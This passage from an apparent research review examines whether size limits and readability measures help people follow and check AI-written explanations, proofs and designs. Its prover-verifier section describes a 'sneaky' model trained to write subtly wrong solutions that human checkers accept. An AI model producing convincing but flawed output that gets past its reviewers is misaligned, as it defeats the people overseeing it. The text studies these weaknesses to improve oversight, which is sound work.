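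Mathematicians' libraries probably vary much more, because mathematicians have studied different subjects for years. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman, 2026) compares the history of mathematics to evolution, in which chance events can have lasting effects. If the comparison is right, an AI could not use the structure of mathematics alone to work out which concepts people know. Somebody would have to give it a list of those concepts, which would contain far more information about people than a memory limit does.

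Mathlib is a convenient starting point, but nobody knows all 460,000 of its elements, and it doesn't record who knows which ones. Even small gaps in a reader's knowledge matter. If a reader knows 95% of the names an AI uses without explanation, and the gaps fall at random, they have about an 81% chance of knowing all four names in a given line, but only a 36% chance of knowing all the names in an argument that relies on 20. In practice, gaps cluster by subject. A number theorist may know nearly every name in a number theory proof but very few in a proof about fluid flow. So if developers prepare several libraries to handle the expertise reversal effect, they should probably base them on which subjects readers have studied as well as how much they know overall.

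## Experiments on whether people can follow explanations kept within limits

A text can be short and use familiar names but still confuse readers, so measurements of Mathlib's texts can't show whether size limits help people. Testing that requires varying the size of an explanation and measuring how well people follow it. A few groups have done this, mostly with sets of rules that a computer had learned or could have learned. They largely agree on what slows readers down, but they provide much less evidence that a limit set in advance would keep readers from making mistakes.

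### Rules about aliens

In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018) studied which features make an explanation hard to check. They told participants about an AI system that recommends meals to aliens. Participants saw observations about an alien, a recommended meal and a list of rules describing the alien's preferences. They then had to decide whether the meal agreed with the rules. One rule, for example, defined "windy" as coughing or checking the news, and another might recommend fruit and grains on windy weekends. A second version had the same structure but was about medicines.

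The researchers chose aliens so that participants would have no prior knowledge of what a coughing alien should eat. Each question was about a different alien, so participants couldn't carry anything over from the last one. The rules stayed on the screen throughout, along with a dictionary listing which foods counted as grains, spices and so on.

Some participants saw lists of 2, 6 or 10 lines, with two or five terms in each recommendation. Others saw between one and five newly defined concepts, each either given its own name and line or written out in full wherever a rule used it. A third group saw rules that varied in how often they repeated the same conditions. The researchers recruited 600 people online and kept the 452 who did well enough on practice questions.

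Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, recruited 900 people for a similar experiment and kept 367 of them. They added two tasks, one in which participants had to choose a suitable recommendation themselves and one in which they had to work out whether changing one observation would change the answer. The table gives the estimated change in response time, in seconds, among people who answered correctly.

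| Change to the explanation | Narayanan, meals | Narayanan, medicines | Lage, meals | Lage, medicines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One more line | +3.8 | +3.3 | +1.0 | +1.2 |
| One more term per recommendation | +1.3 | +1.7 | +1.6 | +2.4 |
| One more new concept | +8.4 | +4.6 | +5.9 | +6.0 |
| Writing concepts out instead of naming them | −15.3 | −11.8 | −7.9 | −13.0 |
| One more repetition of the conditions | +2.4 | +2.1 | +0.9 | +1.9 |

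New concepts had the clearest effect. The number of concepts and whether they were named both affected response time significantly in all four columns, even after correction for the number of tests, whereas repetition did so in only one.

The researchers had expected names for new concepts to save time, but people were 8 to 15 seconds faster without the names. One possible reason is that each name adds a line to the list. An explanation in the first study had three new concepts on average, so naming them added three lines, which would take 10 or 11 seconds at that study's rates and account for most of the difference. In the second study, three more lines would take only about 3 seconds, so something else must have slowed people down. Lage and colleagues suggest that names may make a list harder to scan, because the reader has to find both the line that defines a concept and the line that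 uses it.

This is a warning for a system that shortens its output by inventing names, as Mathlib's contributors do. But the rules in the second study used each named concept only twice, so the names saved very little text. A name that replaces a long definition fifty times would probably be worth the few seconds it takes to learn.

Lage and colleagues found that these changes affected accuracy much less than time, and none of the effects on accuracy was significant. In the first study, accuracy fell slightly as the lists got longer, but in the medical version it rose with the number of new concepts, perhaps because people concentrated harder. The researchers had told participants to put accuracy before speed and had excluded anyone who failed the practice questions, so participants probably dealt with most of the extra difficulty by taking longer. In pilot studies that asked people to answer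 quickly or within a time limit, accuracy was much lower. Limiting the size of explanations may therefore prevent mistakes mainly when reviewers are in a hurry.

Performance also depended on the task. People took about 9 to 21 seconds longer to work out the effect of a changed observation than to choose a recommendation, and they generally made more mistakes. The explanations were equally complex, so no parameter that describes only the text could account for the difference. A developer who wants engineers to work out what happens if a part fails may need stricter limits than one who only wants them to confirm that a design follows its own rules.

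People also rated the explanations that took them longer as harder to use. Lage and colleagues point out that online workers earn more per hour when they finish quickly, which alone could explain why the two measures agree. Ratings may therefore not be a good substitute for timing.

Removing prior knowledge made it easier to isolate the effects of length and new concepts, but it also removed the concept library. Every reader started with the same dictionary, and nobody had time to practise "windy" until it became a chunk, so the studies can't show how much faster an expert reads a line full of familiar terms, or whether a name still adds six seconds after a week of use. The rules were also true by definition. Participants could check whether a meal agreed with a rule, but they couldn't notice that a rule was wrong, which is a separate ability that needs its own experiments.

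### The cognitive window

Researchers have also studied whether people can use an explanation after they have put it away. This work goes back to the computer scientist Donald Michie, who in 1988 distinguished three levels of machine learning, as *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recounts. A weak learner gets better at predicting as it sees more data. A strong learner also states what it has learned in explicit symbols. An ultra-strong learner communicates this so well that people perform better themselves. The paper recommends the ultra-strong standard for AI systems that do science. It adds that such a system should model each recipient's background knowledge, which the developers of a restricted AI would want to avoid.

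In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) tried to predict which explanations would meet Michie's standard. They defined the effect of an explanation as people's accuracy on new problems after studying it, minus their accuracy after studying only examples. The effect can be negative, so a correct explanation can do harm. They proposed that an explanation helps only if it falls within a "cognitive window" with two limits.

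The first limit concerns how much a person can learn. Ai and colleagues picture a learner who searches through possible sets of rules for one that fits the examples. Suppose that every rule follows one of m templates, and that each template has a conclusion and up to j conditions. Each of these 1 + j places holds one of p basic concepts, such as "is a legal move". One rule can then take at most m × p^(1+j) forms, and a set of n rules can take

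B = mⁿ × p^((1+j)n)

forms. The first conjecture is that any group of people has some largest n that all its members can comprehend, and that B for this n is the largest space they can search. In the experiment with the Island Game, described below, m was 4, p was 2 and j was 2, so one rule had 4 × 2³ = 32 possible forms. Two rules had 1,024, four had about a million and seven had about 34 billion. As long as the templates and basic concepts stay the same, this bound is just a limit on the number of rules.

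The second limit concerns the effort of applying the rules. Ai and colleagues add up the symbols that a person must deal with at each stage. An unknown costs 1, a number or word costs as much as it has characters, and a relation costs 1 plus the cost of everything it relates. Their example is finding a legal move in noughts and crosses:

| Stage | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ask which position can follow the current one | 1 for "move", 10 for the current board, 1 for the unknown answer | 12 |
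| Fill in the answer | 1 for "move", 10 for the current board, 10 for the new board | 21 |
| Note that the search has succeeded | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | 34 |

A board has a cost of 10, one for each of its nine squares and one for the board itself as a relation. The cost of a whole strategy is the sum of the costs of its stages, counted in the same way. Ai and colleagues then compare this with the cost of a strategy that uses as few basic concepts as possible, which represents how people would solve the problem without help.

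The second conjecture combines the two limits. Under it, an explanation does harm if its rules belong to a space larger than B, which makes them too long to learn, and brings no benefit if applying the rules takes at least as much work as solving the problem without help.

The idea of a shortcut is useful in a reader model, because a memory limit alone cannot exclude an explanation that is easy to follow but pointless. Ai and colleagues' measure of mental effort is less convincing. It assigns a board a value of 10 for everyone, although experienced players recognise patterns, as chess masters do. It also ignores the work needed to apply a basic concept. Their program's strategies rely on counting pairs, where a pair is two of a player's marks in a line whose third square is empty. The measure treats this as a simple look-up, but a beginner has to search the board for pairs.

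### The Island Game

Ai and colleagues tested the window with strategies that a program had learned for noughts and crosses. If a player can win in one move, the strategy is to make that move. To win in two, the player should make a move that leaves them with two pairs and their opponent with none, because the opponent can then block only one. The strategy for winning in three moves adds conditions on the number of pairs after each move and takes seven rules to write out.

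Ai and colleagues first ran three trials with ordinary noughts and crosses, on undergraduates at Imperial College London, pupils at a German middle school and online workers. The explanations had no consistent effect in any group. The researchers think that the adults already knew the game too well to improve, and that the explanations overwhelmed the pupils.

They then disguised noughts and crosses as the Island Game, an equivalent game with a different layout. Players compete for nine territories on three islands, and the winner is the first to hold a whole island or three territories with the same resource. Participants answered 15 questions, trained on nine and then answered 15 more. During training, everyone learned which of two moves was correct, and half also saw an explanation in words and pictures.

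The main analysis covered 58 online participants with middling initial scores, 29 in each group. On two-move wins, people who had seen explanations did better afterwards than those who had not (p = 0.028). On three-move wins, the two groups started equal, but people who saw explanations got worse (p = 0.005). Explanations made no significant difference to one-move wins.

The window predicts this pattern because the one-move rule offers no shortcut, the two-move strategy is short and offers one, and the three-move strategy is too long. The harm is the most interesting result because the explanations were correct, yet people would have done better without them. Ai and colleagues suggest that people learned only part of the long strategy. By contrast, no change in the rules significantly reduced accuracy in the second alien study. One likely reason is that those readers could keep looking at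 the rules, whereas players of the Island Game had to remember them. A reviewer who can keep looking at a design is more like the readers in the alien study, so the harm may matter more for training engineers than for reviewing designs.

The evidence for the limit itself is weak, mainly because of how Ai and colleagues estimated it. They asked participants to describe their strategies in writing and counted how many parts of the three-move strategy each answer mentioned. From this they estimated that online participants could handle two rules and students four. The online answers came from 30 other people in the same experiment, and the students' answers came from the same small group that took the performance test. Ai and colleagues then used these estimates, which were themselves based on three-move wins, to explain why the three-move explanations did harm. Written answers may also underestimate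 what people have learned, because people can often do things they can't describe.

The three strategies also have one, two and seven rules, so any limit from two to six would have fitted the results equally well. That range includes most of the memory limits a developer might seriously consider. An earlier chess program, also described by Ai and colleagues, limited each definition to between five and nine rules because of Miller's famous number. A limit of seven rules for the whole strategy would have allowed the seven-rule strategy, which did harm.

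The statistics are not very strong either. A cautious analyst testing three kinds of question would require a p-value below about 0.017, and the harm meets that threshold but the benefit does not. The student sample had 13 people, and the performance analysis included nine of them. Only two of those nine had learned without explanations, and the results varied too much to show an effect.

### Order and wording

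In *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022) examined whether the order in which people learn concepts matters. They taught people to merge two sorted rows of fruit into one and to sort a mixed row by weight. The weights were hidden, so people had to compare two fruits at a time on a balance. Merging is part of an efficient way to sort, and half of the participants learned it first. Some people in each half also saw explanations of merging based on rules that a program had learned.

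The researchers conjectured that knowing one concept helps people learn another if it reduces the number of possible definitions they must search through. Someone who already knows merging needs three rules to define sorting, chosen from eight concepts. Someone who does not needs five rules, chosen from six. As a measure of the search, the researchers multiply the number of rules by the logarithm of the number of concepts:

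3 × ln 8 ≈ 6.2, compared with 5 × ln 6 ≈ 9.0

So merging should come first, even though it makes the library larger. Ai and colleagues analysed 79 of 124 online participants, those with roughly average scores on a reasoning test, and found that people who learned merging first sorted better (p = 0.001). This fits the conjecture, but the timing of the test could be a simpler explanation. Everyone took the sorting test last, so people who learned sorting first waited longer before being tested and did another task in between. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that they could not rule out such effects.

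The explanations had no significant effect on scores in either task. The researchers take this as support for the window, because applying the explained rules for merging takes no less mental effort than solving the task without help. But the conjecture is consistent with either no effect or harm in such cases, so only a clear benefit would have counted against it. A null result from groups of this size is a weak test of the conjecture.

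If order does matter, a list of familiar concepts doesn't fully describe what a reader needs, because a system could keep every line within its limits and still introduce ideas in an unhelpful order. A developer could require the system to explain simpler components first. A program could enforce this without information about people, as long as it can identify which definitions depend on which.

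The most recent trial also compared different ways of wording the same strategy. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) taught people to find a fault in an electrical circuit by choosing the test that divides the possible causes most evenly. With eight equally likely causes, a test that splits them four and four provides 1 bit of information, while one that splits them seven and one provides about 0.54. The researchers then tested whether people could use the same strategy to find a blocked water pipe or a number in an ordered list.

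One group learned from examples alone. Another also read short explanations by experts, and a third read longer ones that language models had written from a program's rules. Three language models, including the two that wrote the final wording, had rated such model-written explanations above the fixed templates that researchers used in earlier experiments. Among the 144 people in the analysis, the planned tests showed no significant difference between the groups on any of the three problems.

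In a further analysis of the 56 people who did best on their first question, those given expert explanations outperformed the other two groups on circuits by about one standard deviation. People given the longer explanations did no better than those given none. Ai and colleagues attribute this to the longer explanations' length and complexity, which the models that rated the explanations had not penalised. That is plausible, but they looked at this subgroup only after the planned tests had failed, and the explanations differed in more than length. The language models were from early 2025, so newer ones might write or judge explanations better.

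The lack of an overall effect is not strong evidence against explanations. By a rough calculation, comparing 40 people who learned alone with 62 who read the longer explanations had about a one-third chance of missing a benefit of 0.48 standard deviations, the average for worked examples in mathematics. The ratings are more concerning, because they did not predict what people would learn even though they came from models with a rich knowledge of human writing. So a developer who used such a model to score a restricted AI's drafts might not get clearer explanations.

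### How tutors judge the size of a step

The closest evidence on step length comes from research on software that teaches students to write proofs. In one early experiment, a student wrote a correct and relevant line, but the tutor replied, "One cannot directly deduce that." The software needed some way to recognise steps that were too large.

Schiller and Benzmüller (2009), in *Granularity-Adaptive Proof Presentation*, start with a proof in which each inference applies exactly one definition, theorem or lemma. For example, if U is a subset of V and V is a subset of W, one inference shows that U is a subset of W, though a basic system of logic would need several. Their program combines neighbouring inferences into candidate steps and classifies each candidate as too small, appropriate or too big. It uses about twenty general features, including the number of inferences, the number of different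 concepts, whether the student has mastered those concepts, whether the step introduces a new assumption and whether the text names the rule used.

The researchers tried this on a textbook proof that A ∩ (B ∪ C) = (A ∩ B) ∪ (A ∩ C). Most of the textbook's steps contain one inference, but one step applies the definition of intersection twice and then a law of logic. The researchers wrote one set of classification rules by hand and generated another by computer. Both sets reproduced the textbook's step sizes, but the generated rules had been fitted to the same proof. Both sets also mention unions and intersections by name, so parts of them would not apply to a proof about prime numbers.

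*Towards an Intelligent Tutor for Mathematical Proofs* (2012) reports a broader test, in which four expert tutors judged steps that contained one or a few inferences. The tutors judged 93%, 69%, 83% and 96% of the single-inference steps appropriate. Agreement between the tutors was only moderate once the researchers allowed for how they called most steps appropriate. The number of inferences in a step was the best predictor of the judgements that at least three tutors shared.

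That favours a thin reader model, because a program can easily count inferences. But the analysis left out the steps on which tutors were more divided, where a plain count is most likely to fail. Software also learned some tutors' judgements better than others', so a developer who used such judgements would partly be choosing whose taste to follow.

The same paper provides some evidence about how many inferences students skip when nobody tells them how large a step to take. Tutors had marked 116 of 144 steps from one exercise on relations as correct. A program that could fill in at most four missing inferences verified 113 of these and accepted none of the incorrect ones. So students in this exercise rarely left out more than about four inferences at a time. A developer might take one inference as a cautious setting and four as a generous one.

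However, both numbers describe what people write or what tutors want students to write, and tutors may ask for extra steps to check that a student understands. None of these experiments tested whether readers could follow steps of different sizes. A step that suits a student's homework could easily be too small for a mathematician reading the same proof.

Step length also depends on which lemmas are in the library. A step that contained three inferences contains only one after a lemma combining them is added. *Towards an Intelligent Tutor for Mathematical Proofs* gives an example in which the classifier labels a two-inference step too small because the student has mastered both concepts. The system keeps a record of what each student has mastered for this purpose.

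Computing time is a poor substitute for counting inferences. Another teaching program, the EPGY environment, accepts a student's step if an automated prover can verify it within four or five seconds. According to *Towards an Intelligent Tutor for Mathematical Proofs*, this time limit does not indicate how complex the step is. A faster prover would accept larger jumps, even though the students had not changed.

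### Predicting results with new material

A limit is useful only if it works for explanations that researchers have not yet tested. The two alien studies partly test this, because they used the same kind of rules with different people and questions. Going from 2 lines to 10 should add 26 to 30 seconds at the rates in the first study, but only 8 or 9 at the rates in the second. The predictions for new concepts agree better. Going from one concept to five should add 18 to 34 seconds according to the first study and about 24 according to the second.

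The comparison is imperfect because the second study averaged over three tasks. Even so, if the effect of an added line can differ threefold between two similar experiments, there is little reason to expect it to stay the same for an engineering report. The finding that new concepts make explanations harder to follow seems more robust. A developer could reasonably use it to choose between two drafts, but has little basis for rejecting a draft for having five new concepts instead of four. Both studies fitted straight lines to their results, so they could not identify a point at which readers suddenly fail.

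The cognitive window predicts such a point, but Ai and colleagues did not estimate its limit on the number of rules again in either of their later trials. A proper test would estimate the limit with one group of people and one game, then predict the results for another group and another game. The new strategies should have three, four, five and six rules, since the Island Game provides no information about that range. Half of the participants should also practise the basic concepts, such as pairs, until they recognise them at a glance. Practice should not change the limit much if it is on the number of rules. If it is on chunks, people who have practised should learn longer strategies, and a developer would have to set a different limit for each concept library.

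## Experiments on whether people catch errors in readable output

Reviewers of a restricted AI's work will have to find mistakes in it, and the experiments about aliens did not test whether people can do this. Readable text does not protect anyone if a reviewer understands every line of a flawed design and still approves it.

Following an argument requires seeing how its lines connect, but finding an error often also requires thinking of something that isn't on the page, such as a case the argument overlooks. Readers may also not be looking for errors. Inglis and Alcock point out in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs* that people who read a proof to understand it usually start by assuming it is valid, because they trust its author or source. In 1993, Andrew Wiles announced a proof that would settle Fermat's Last Theorem, and the world briefly believed it. According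 to Live Science's *Proof by intimidation*, a reviewer then found a significant flaw, which took Wiles another year to fix.

### Seeing how a prediction works

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested whether people who can see how a prediction model works are better at noticing its mistakes. In four experiments, 3,800 people recruited online estimated the prices of apartments with the help of a model. In the first experiment, everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment and the same predicted price. Some also saw the model's formula, while others saw only its output, and the model used either two of the facts or all eight. The two-fact formula was

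price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

For each of 12 apartments, participants guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, a combination the model handled badly. One was a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms. It had sold for $649,000, but the formula gives $1,190,000. The researchers invented the other, which had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The formula gives 1,050,000 + 726,000 − 260,000 = $1,516,000, also much too high.

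People who saw the two-fact formula guessed the model's predictions best, while those who saw the eight-fact formula did worst, even worse than people who saw no formula. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) similarly found that people worked out a model's output less accurately when doing so took more operations. So limiting the size of a formula seems to help people follow it.

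People who saw a formula corrected the model's mistaken price for the three-bathroom apartment less than people who saw no formula (p = 0.003). On ordinary apartments, people who saw the short formula followed the model no more closely than people who saw only the output of the eight-fact model. Both groups would have done better to accept their model's predictions unchanged.

The later experiments examined when this harm occurs:

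| Experiment | People | Main feature | Did seeing a formula make people correct the three-bathroom price less? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Yes |
| 2 | 750 | Prices cut to a tenth | Yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated every price before they saw the model | No significant difference |
| 4, no warning | 397 | People no longer guessed the model's prediction | Yes |
| 4, with warning | 403 | A message pointed out the unusual number of bathrooms | No significant difference |

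One possible explanation is anchoring. People who understood the formula could guess its prediction well, and this high guess may have raised their own estimates. But the harm persisted in the fourth experiment, where nobody had to guess, so anchoring can't be the whole explanation. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues attribute the harm mainly to information overload. But the fourth experiment used only the two-fact formula, which has three numbers, within a memory limit of four. People may have studied the formula instead of looking at the apartment.

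Both remedies changed the review without changing the formula. An engineer could similarly sketch a reasonable design before opening the AI's version. Warnings require a way to recognise unusual cases, and the researchers suggest training a separate model to do this. A developer should probably keep that model separate from the restricted AI, since a faulty system might not flag the cases it gets wrong. The participants were members of the public, and property experts might have noticed the bathrooms without help.

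### Checking short rules for a robot

Engineers can write rules for a robot in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time such as "always stay away from red players" or "reach the flag within 20 steps". Researchers often claim that people can easily interpret such rules. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, looked at 25 papers containing such claims and found no tests on anyone besides the papers' own authors.

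The three MIT Lincoln Laboratory researchers then tested 62 people. Each question showed the starting position of a capture-the-flag game on a grid and a specification, which is a set of rules that the robot's plan must obey. Participants decided whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win and, if not, whether the rules allowed a losing plan or no plan at all. As an invented example, a specification might require the robot to reach the flag within 20 steps and never touch a red player. This sounds sensible but is invalid, because the robot must also bring the flag home to win.

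Participants answered 45% of the questions correctly, compared with the 33% expected from guessing among the three options. The specifications appeared as formulas, indented English text or decision trees. People preferred the English text, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy. Training in formal methods helped only modestly, with a correlation of 0.28 between familiarity and score. The 13 people with the most training were very confident, and equally so whether they were right or wrong. The others were slightly more confident when they were right, but the difference was too small to be useful.

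Participants were also biased towards approval. More often than not, they judged valid specifications correctly but also approved specifications that allowed the robot to lose. Siu and colleagues found signs of the same bias when they reanalysed data from *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), a study of people trained in a related logic.

This bias makes overall accuracy a poor measure of legibility. If 90 out of 100 designs are sound, a reviewer who approves everything is right 90% of the time and catches no errors. Experiments on legibility should therefore report the share of errors that readers catch separately from the share of correct outputs they accept.

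People may have approved too much because they stopped looking once they found one winning plan. In a follow-up with 55 people, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024, *STL*) tried to make participants search more thoroughly. Participants could answer only "valid" or "invalid". Some had to draw three winning plans before answering "valid", or one losing plan before answering "invalid". One group of these participants also had software that checked whether their plans obeyed the rules.

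The groups that drew plans spent nearly twice as long on the task but did not score significantly better. They got 66% right without the software and 67% with it, compared with 62% for people who drew nothing. If we assume people either know an answer or guess at random, the overall accuracy of 65% means they knew about 30% of the answers. The equivalent figure for the first experiment is about 18%.

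Drawing plans may even have misled some people. When a specification was invalid, wrong answers were more likely than right ones to come with plans that obeyed the rules. The participants who gave these wrong answers had presumably found winning plans and taken them as evidence that no losing plan existed. One participant used a better method, imagining that the robot was trying to get caught and asking whether the rules would stop it.

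Neither experiment found that the size of a specification significantly affected accuracy. The specifications in the first had between 17 and 49 symbols and at most four levels of nesting, so a much wider range might well show an effect. But a reader also has to consider every plan that the rules allow, and a memory limit applies only to the number of items in the rules. If a robot can choose between five moves at each of 30 steps, there are 5³⁰, or about 10²¹, possible sequences of moves. A rule that excludes 99.9% of them still leaves about 10¹⁸.

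Hurley and colleagues suggest that software could show reviewers plans that barely satisfy a specification, since these are the most likely to reveal a problem. A restricted AI could produce such examples without any information about people. But the participants in both experiments were mostly novices, and real reviewers would know more about the system they were checking.

### How mathematicians judge short proofs

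Mathematicians check arguments as part of their job, and they are good at finding clear mistakes. Inglis and Alcock showed six short proofs to 12 mathematicians and 18 first-year undergraduates. Three of the proofs contained clear mistakes, and the mathematicians reliably rejected them. All 12 mathematicians rejected one nine-line proof, compared with 55% of the students.

The mathematicians disagreed about the other three proofs, and split six to six on one of them. One mathematician called this proof "probably valid" but objected that it relied on "the properties of *e*" and left many assumptions hidden. Another could not tell which definitions the author had started from. In an earlier study by Keith Weber, eight mathematicians were unanimous on only two of four elementary proofs, and one or two dissented on each of the others.

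Such small groups can't show how common disagreement is. Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013), in *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, asked 109 mathematicians about one calculus proof and again found substantial disagreement. People who had accepted the proof usually kept their opinion after reading an objection raised by other mathematicians. This suggests that mathematicians have different standards for what a proof may leave out, and that those who accepted this one had not merely overlooked a problem.

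Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, found more agreement. Their 94 mathematicians had a strong consensus that typical proofs were valid, and disagreed mainly about a visual argument and one that relied on a computer. This is reassuring for ordinary mathematics, but a restricted AI might produce many arguments that mathematicians consider unusual.

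A thin reader model could settle some of these disputes in advance. A strict limit on step length would require an author to state which property of *e* a line uses, and the concept library would specify the definition of *e*. Reviewers might still dislike the choice of library, but they would all judge the proof by the same written standard.

Inglis and Alcock also recorded where people looked. The mathematicians moved their eyes between lines about 50% more often than the students did, and the extra movements were mostly between neighbouring lines. The students spent a larger share of their time on formulas. Inglis and Alcock think the mathematicians were trying to work out the unstated reasons why one line follows from another. An AI that wrote out every reason would save them this effort, but the effort may be part of how they find errors. Very small steps could therefore conceivably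 make experts less vigilant.

Asking reviewers to be careful may not help much. In *Reading proofs for validation and comprehension*, Panse, Alcock and Inglis (2018) found negligible differences in eye movements between people reading a proof to check it and people reading to understand it. Eye movements can't show what someone is thinking, so the instructions may still have affected how critically people read.

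### Training a model to write for a checker

Developers can also use one AI to make another's output easier to check. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments at OpenAI in which a large language model, the prover, learned to write solutions that a smaller model, the verifier, could judge. The paper calls solutions checkable if the verifier accepts a helpful prover's correct solutions and no prover of the same type can get an incorrect solution accepted. The second condition is valuable because it concerns catching errors, which most measures of readability ignore.

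The researchers first trained a prover solely to answer grade-school mathematics problems correctly. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer and eventually almost unintelligible. Human contractors, who had 45 seconds to judge each solution, became slower and less accurate.

They then trained a prover and a verifier in several rounds:

1. The verifier learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using a mixture of solutions from earlier provers.
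2. The prover receives a random instruction to be either "helpful" or "sneaky". A helpful prover earns rewards for solutions that are correct and convince the verifier, and a sneaky one for solutions that are incorrect and convince it.
3. The next round starts with fresh copies of both models, and the verifier's training data now includes the latest solutions.

In the version that worked best, the reward depends on how far a solution's score is above the average for its batch. Suppose a helpful prover writes three solutions with scores of 3, 1.2 and −1.2, which average 1. If the first is correct, it gets 3 − 1 = 2. If the second is incorrect, it gets −(1.2 − 1) = −0.2. Any solution at or below the average gets −1, so the third does too, even if it is correct. A wrong but fairly convincing solution can therefore get a higher reward than a correct but unconvincing one. Kirchner and colleagues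 also tried a reward that always put correctness first, but training went less well.

As training progressed, the contractors became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, they judged its solutions just as well as those of the original model, which solved far fewer problems. The helpful prover still solved fewer problems than the one trained only to be correct, a gap the researchers call a legibility tax.

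But the contractors became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions. This finding comes from a pilot study with some design flaws, but an automated analysis supports it. GPT-4 rated small portions of the incorrect solutions, and in those from later rounds, only a small part was flawed. For example, one solution translated the words of the problem into the wrong equation. The helpful and sneaky provers were also a single network given different instructions, so the model that had learned to write clear solutions could also write subtly wrong ones.

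Even a small verifier is much richer than a thin reader model, because it belonged to the GPT-4 family and had learned from huge amounts of human text. The researchers had also trained it further on mathematics that included proofs written by people. Training worked similarly with verifiers that had used between about 1/1,000 and 1/63 of the prover's computing power. A verifier at 1/10,000 made training unstable and produced poor legibility, which is discouraging for anyone hoping to shrink the verifier to a few parameters.

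The prover had also started from human-written mathematics, and the training penalised it slightly for moving away from that starting point. This may partly explain why its solutions suited both people and the verifier. A restricted AI would not have such a starting point, and training it against a verifier full of human knowledge would teach it what convinces that verifier. Kirchner and colleagues mention work by Amit and colleagues (2024), who trained provers against a verifier defined by hand. Such a verifier is closer to a thin reader model, though a system might satisfy it without helping human readers.

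*QEDBench* (2026), a test of automated grading for university-level mathematics, reports that grades from standard language-model judges correlate poorly with expert judgement. This suggests that language models are unreliable substitutes for expert readers of harder proofs, so the grade-school results may not carry over to the material a restricted AI would write.

Mathematicians have also started to organise checks of AI-written proofs. In the First Proof challenge, which Orzel describes in *Beauty Is a Trap?*, mathematicians published ten research problems that they had solved but whose proofs they had not released. People had a week to submit AI-written proofs, and working mathematicians then judged whether these were valid. The challenge tests the AI systems, so it doesn't measure how many errors the judges missed. That would require proofs with errors that the organisers already knew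 about.

### Which errors a size limit would expose

Limits on memory and step length should help most when the error is within a single step. If a step uses one familiar rule and a few items, a competent reader can check it and will often notice if it is wrong, as the mathematicians did with clear mistakes. A strict limit on step length would also expose hidden assumptions.

Even these errors are easier to miss in a long text. Combining 64 facts takes 21 steps with a limit of four items per step, but 63 with a limit of two. A reviewer with an hour would have almost three minutes per step with the limit of four and less than one minute with the limit of two.

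Output can meet every limit and still contain errors of omission. The formula for apartment prices is short and its arithmetic is correct, but it leaves out how the number of bathrooms compares with the number of bedrooms. The invented robot specification leaves out the trip home. The false seventh line in the proof about four consecutive numbers leaves out the case where the product is 0. A reader who checks only whether each line follows from the previous ones will probably miss all of these errors.

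A mistake in translating the task has the same effect, because every line after a wrong equation can be correct. A familiar name with an unfamiliar meaning, such as Mathlib's division by zero, also has this effect. The name would count as known in the concept library, and the reader would have no reason to look it up.

Developers could make some omissions more visible by adding requirements unrelated to size, such as a list of the cases the AI has considered and the inputs it has ignored. For the two-fact formula, the ignored inputs would include the number of bedrooms, which might prompt a reader to think about the bathrooms. But the list of ignored inputs would have been empty for the eight-fact formula, which used the number of bedrooms and still overpriced the same apartment because it added up the effect of each fact separately.

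## Readability formulas, restricted vocabularies and code metrics in use

Most of the limits discussed so far come from laboratories, but schools, armed forces and insurance regulators have set numerical limits on writing for decades, and software companies set similar ones for code. Each of these rules is a thin reader model because it describes the reader with a few numbers or a word list. Their use also shows what happens when writers have to meet such a standard.

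### Scoring a text by counting

Rudolf Flesch, a campaigner for plain English, published the best-known readability formula in 1948:

reading ease = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

Higher scores mean easier text, and most writing scores between 0 and 100. Suppose a maintenance report contains the sentence "The operator closed the valve because the pressure in the tank fell below the safety limit." It has 16 words and 24 syllables, so its score is

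206.835 − 1.015 × 16 − 84.6 × 1.5 ≈ 63.7

An editor could split the sentence in two: "The operator closed the valve. The pressure in the tank fell below the safety limit." This version has 7.5 words per sentence and about 1.47 syllables per word, and its score rises to 75.1. The Flesch–Kincaid formula, developed for the US Navy in the 1970s, converts the same counts into a school grade, which the split lowers from above 8 to below 5. But readers no longer know why the operator closed the valve, and may well conclude that closing it made the pressure fall.

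The Dale–Chall formula, also from 1948, uses something closer to a concept library. Edgar Dale and Jeanne Chall used a list of about 3,000 words that American fourth-graders could reliably understand, and counted every other word as difficult:

score = 0.1579 × (percentage of difficult words) + 0.0496 × (words per sentence) + 3.6365

Here, higher scores mean harder text. Reducing the share of difficult words from 10% to 5% lowers the score by 0.79, while shortening sentences from 20 words to 10 lowers it by only 0.50.

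A text limited to familiar words can still use unfamiliar concepts. A ten-year-old knows every word in "Every field is a ring", but not the mathematical concepts that "field" and "ring" refer to. Anderson and Davison (1986), in *Conceptual and Empirical Bases of Readability Formulas*, give the example of "divide" as a noun for the boundary between two drainage basins. Learning this meaning requires learning something about river systems. Rare words can also be easy. "Unladylike" appeared only twice in a collection of five million words, but most children can work it out from its parts.

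### Scores in insurance law

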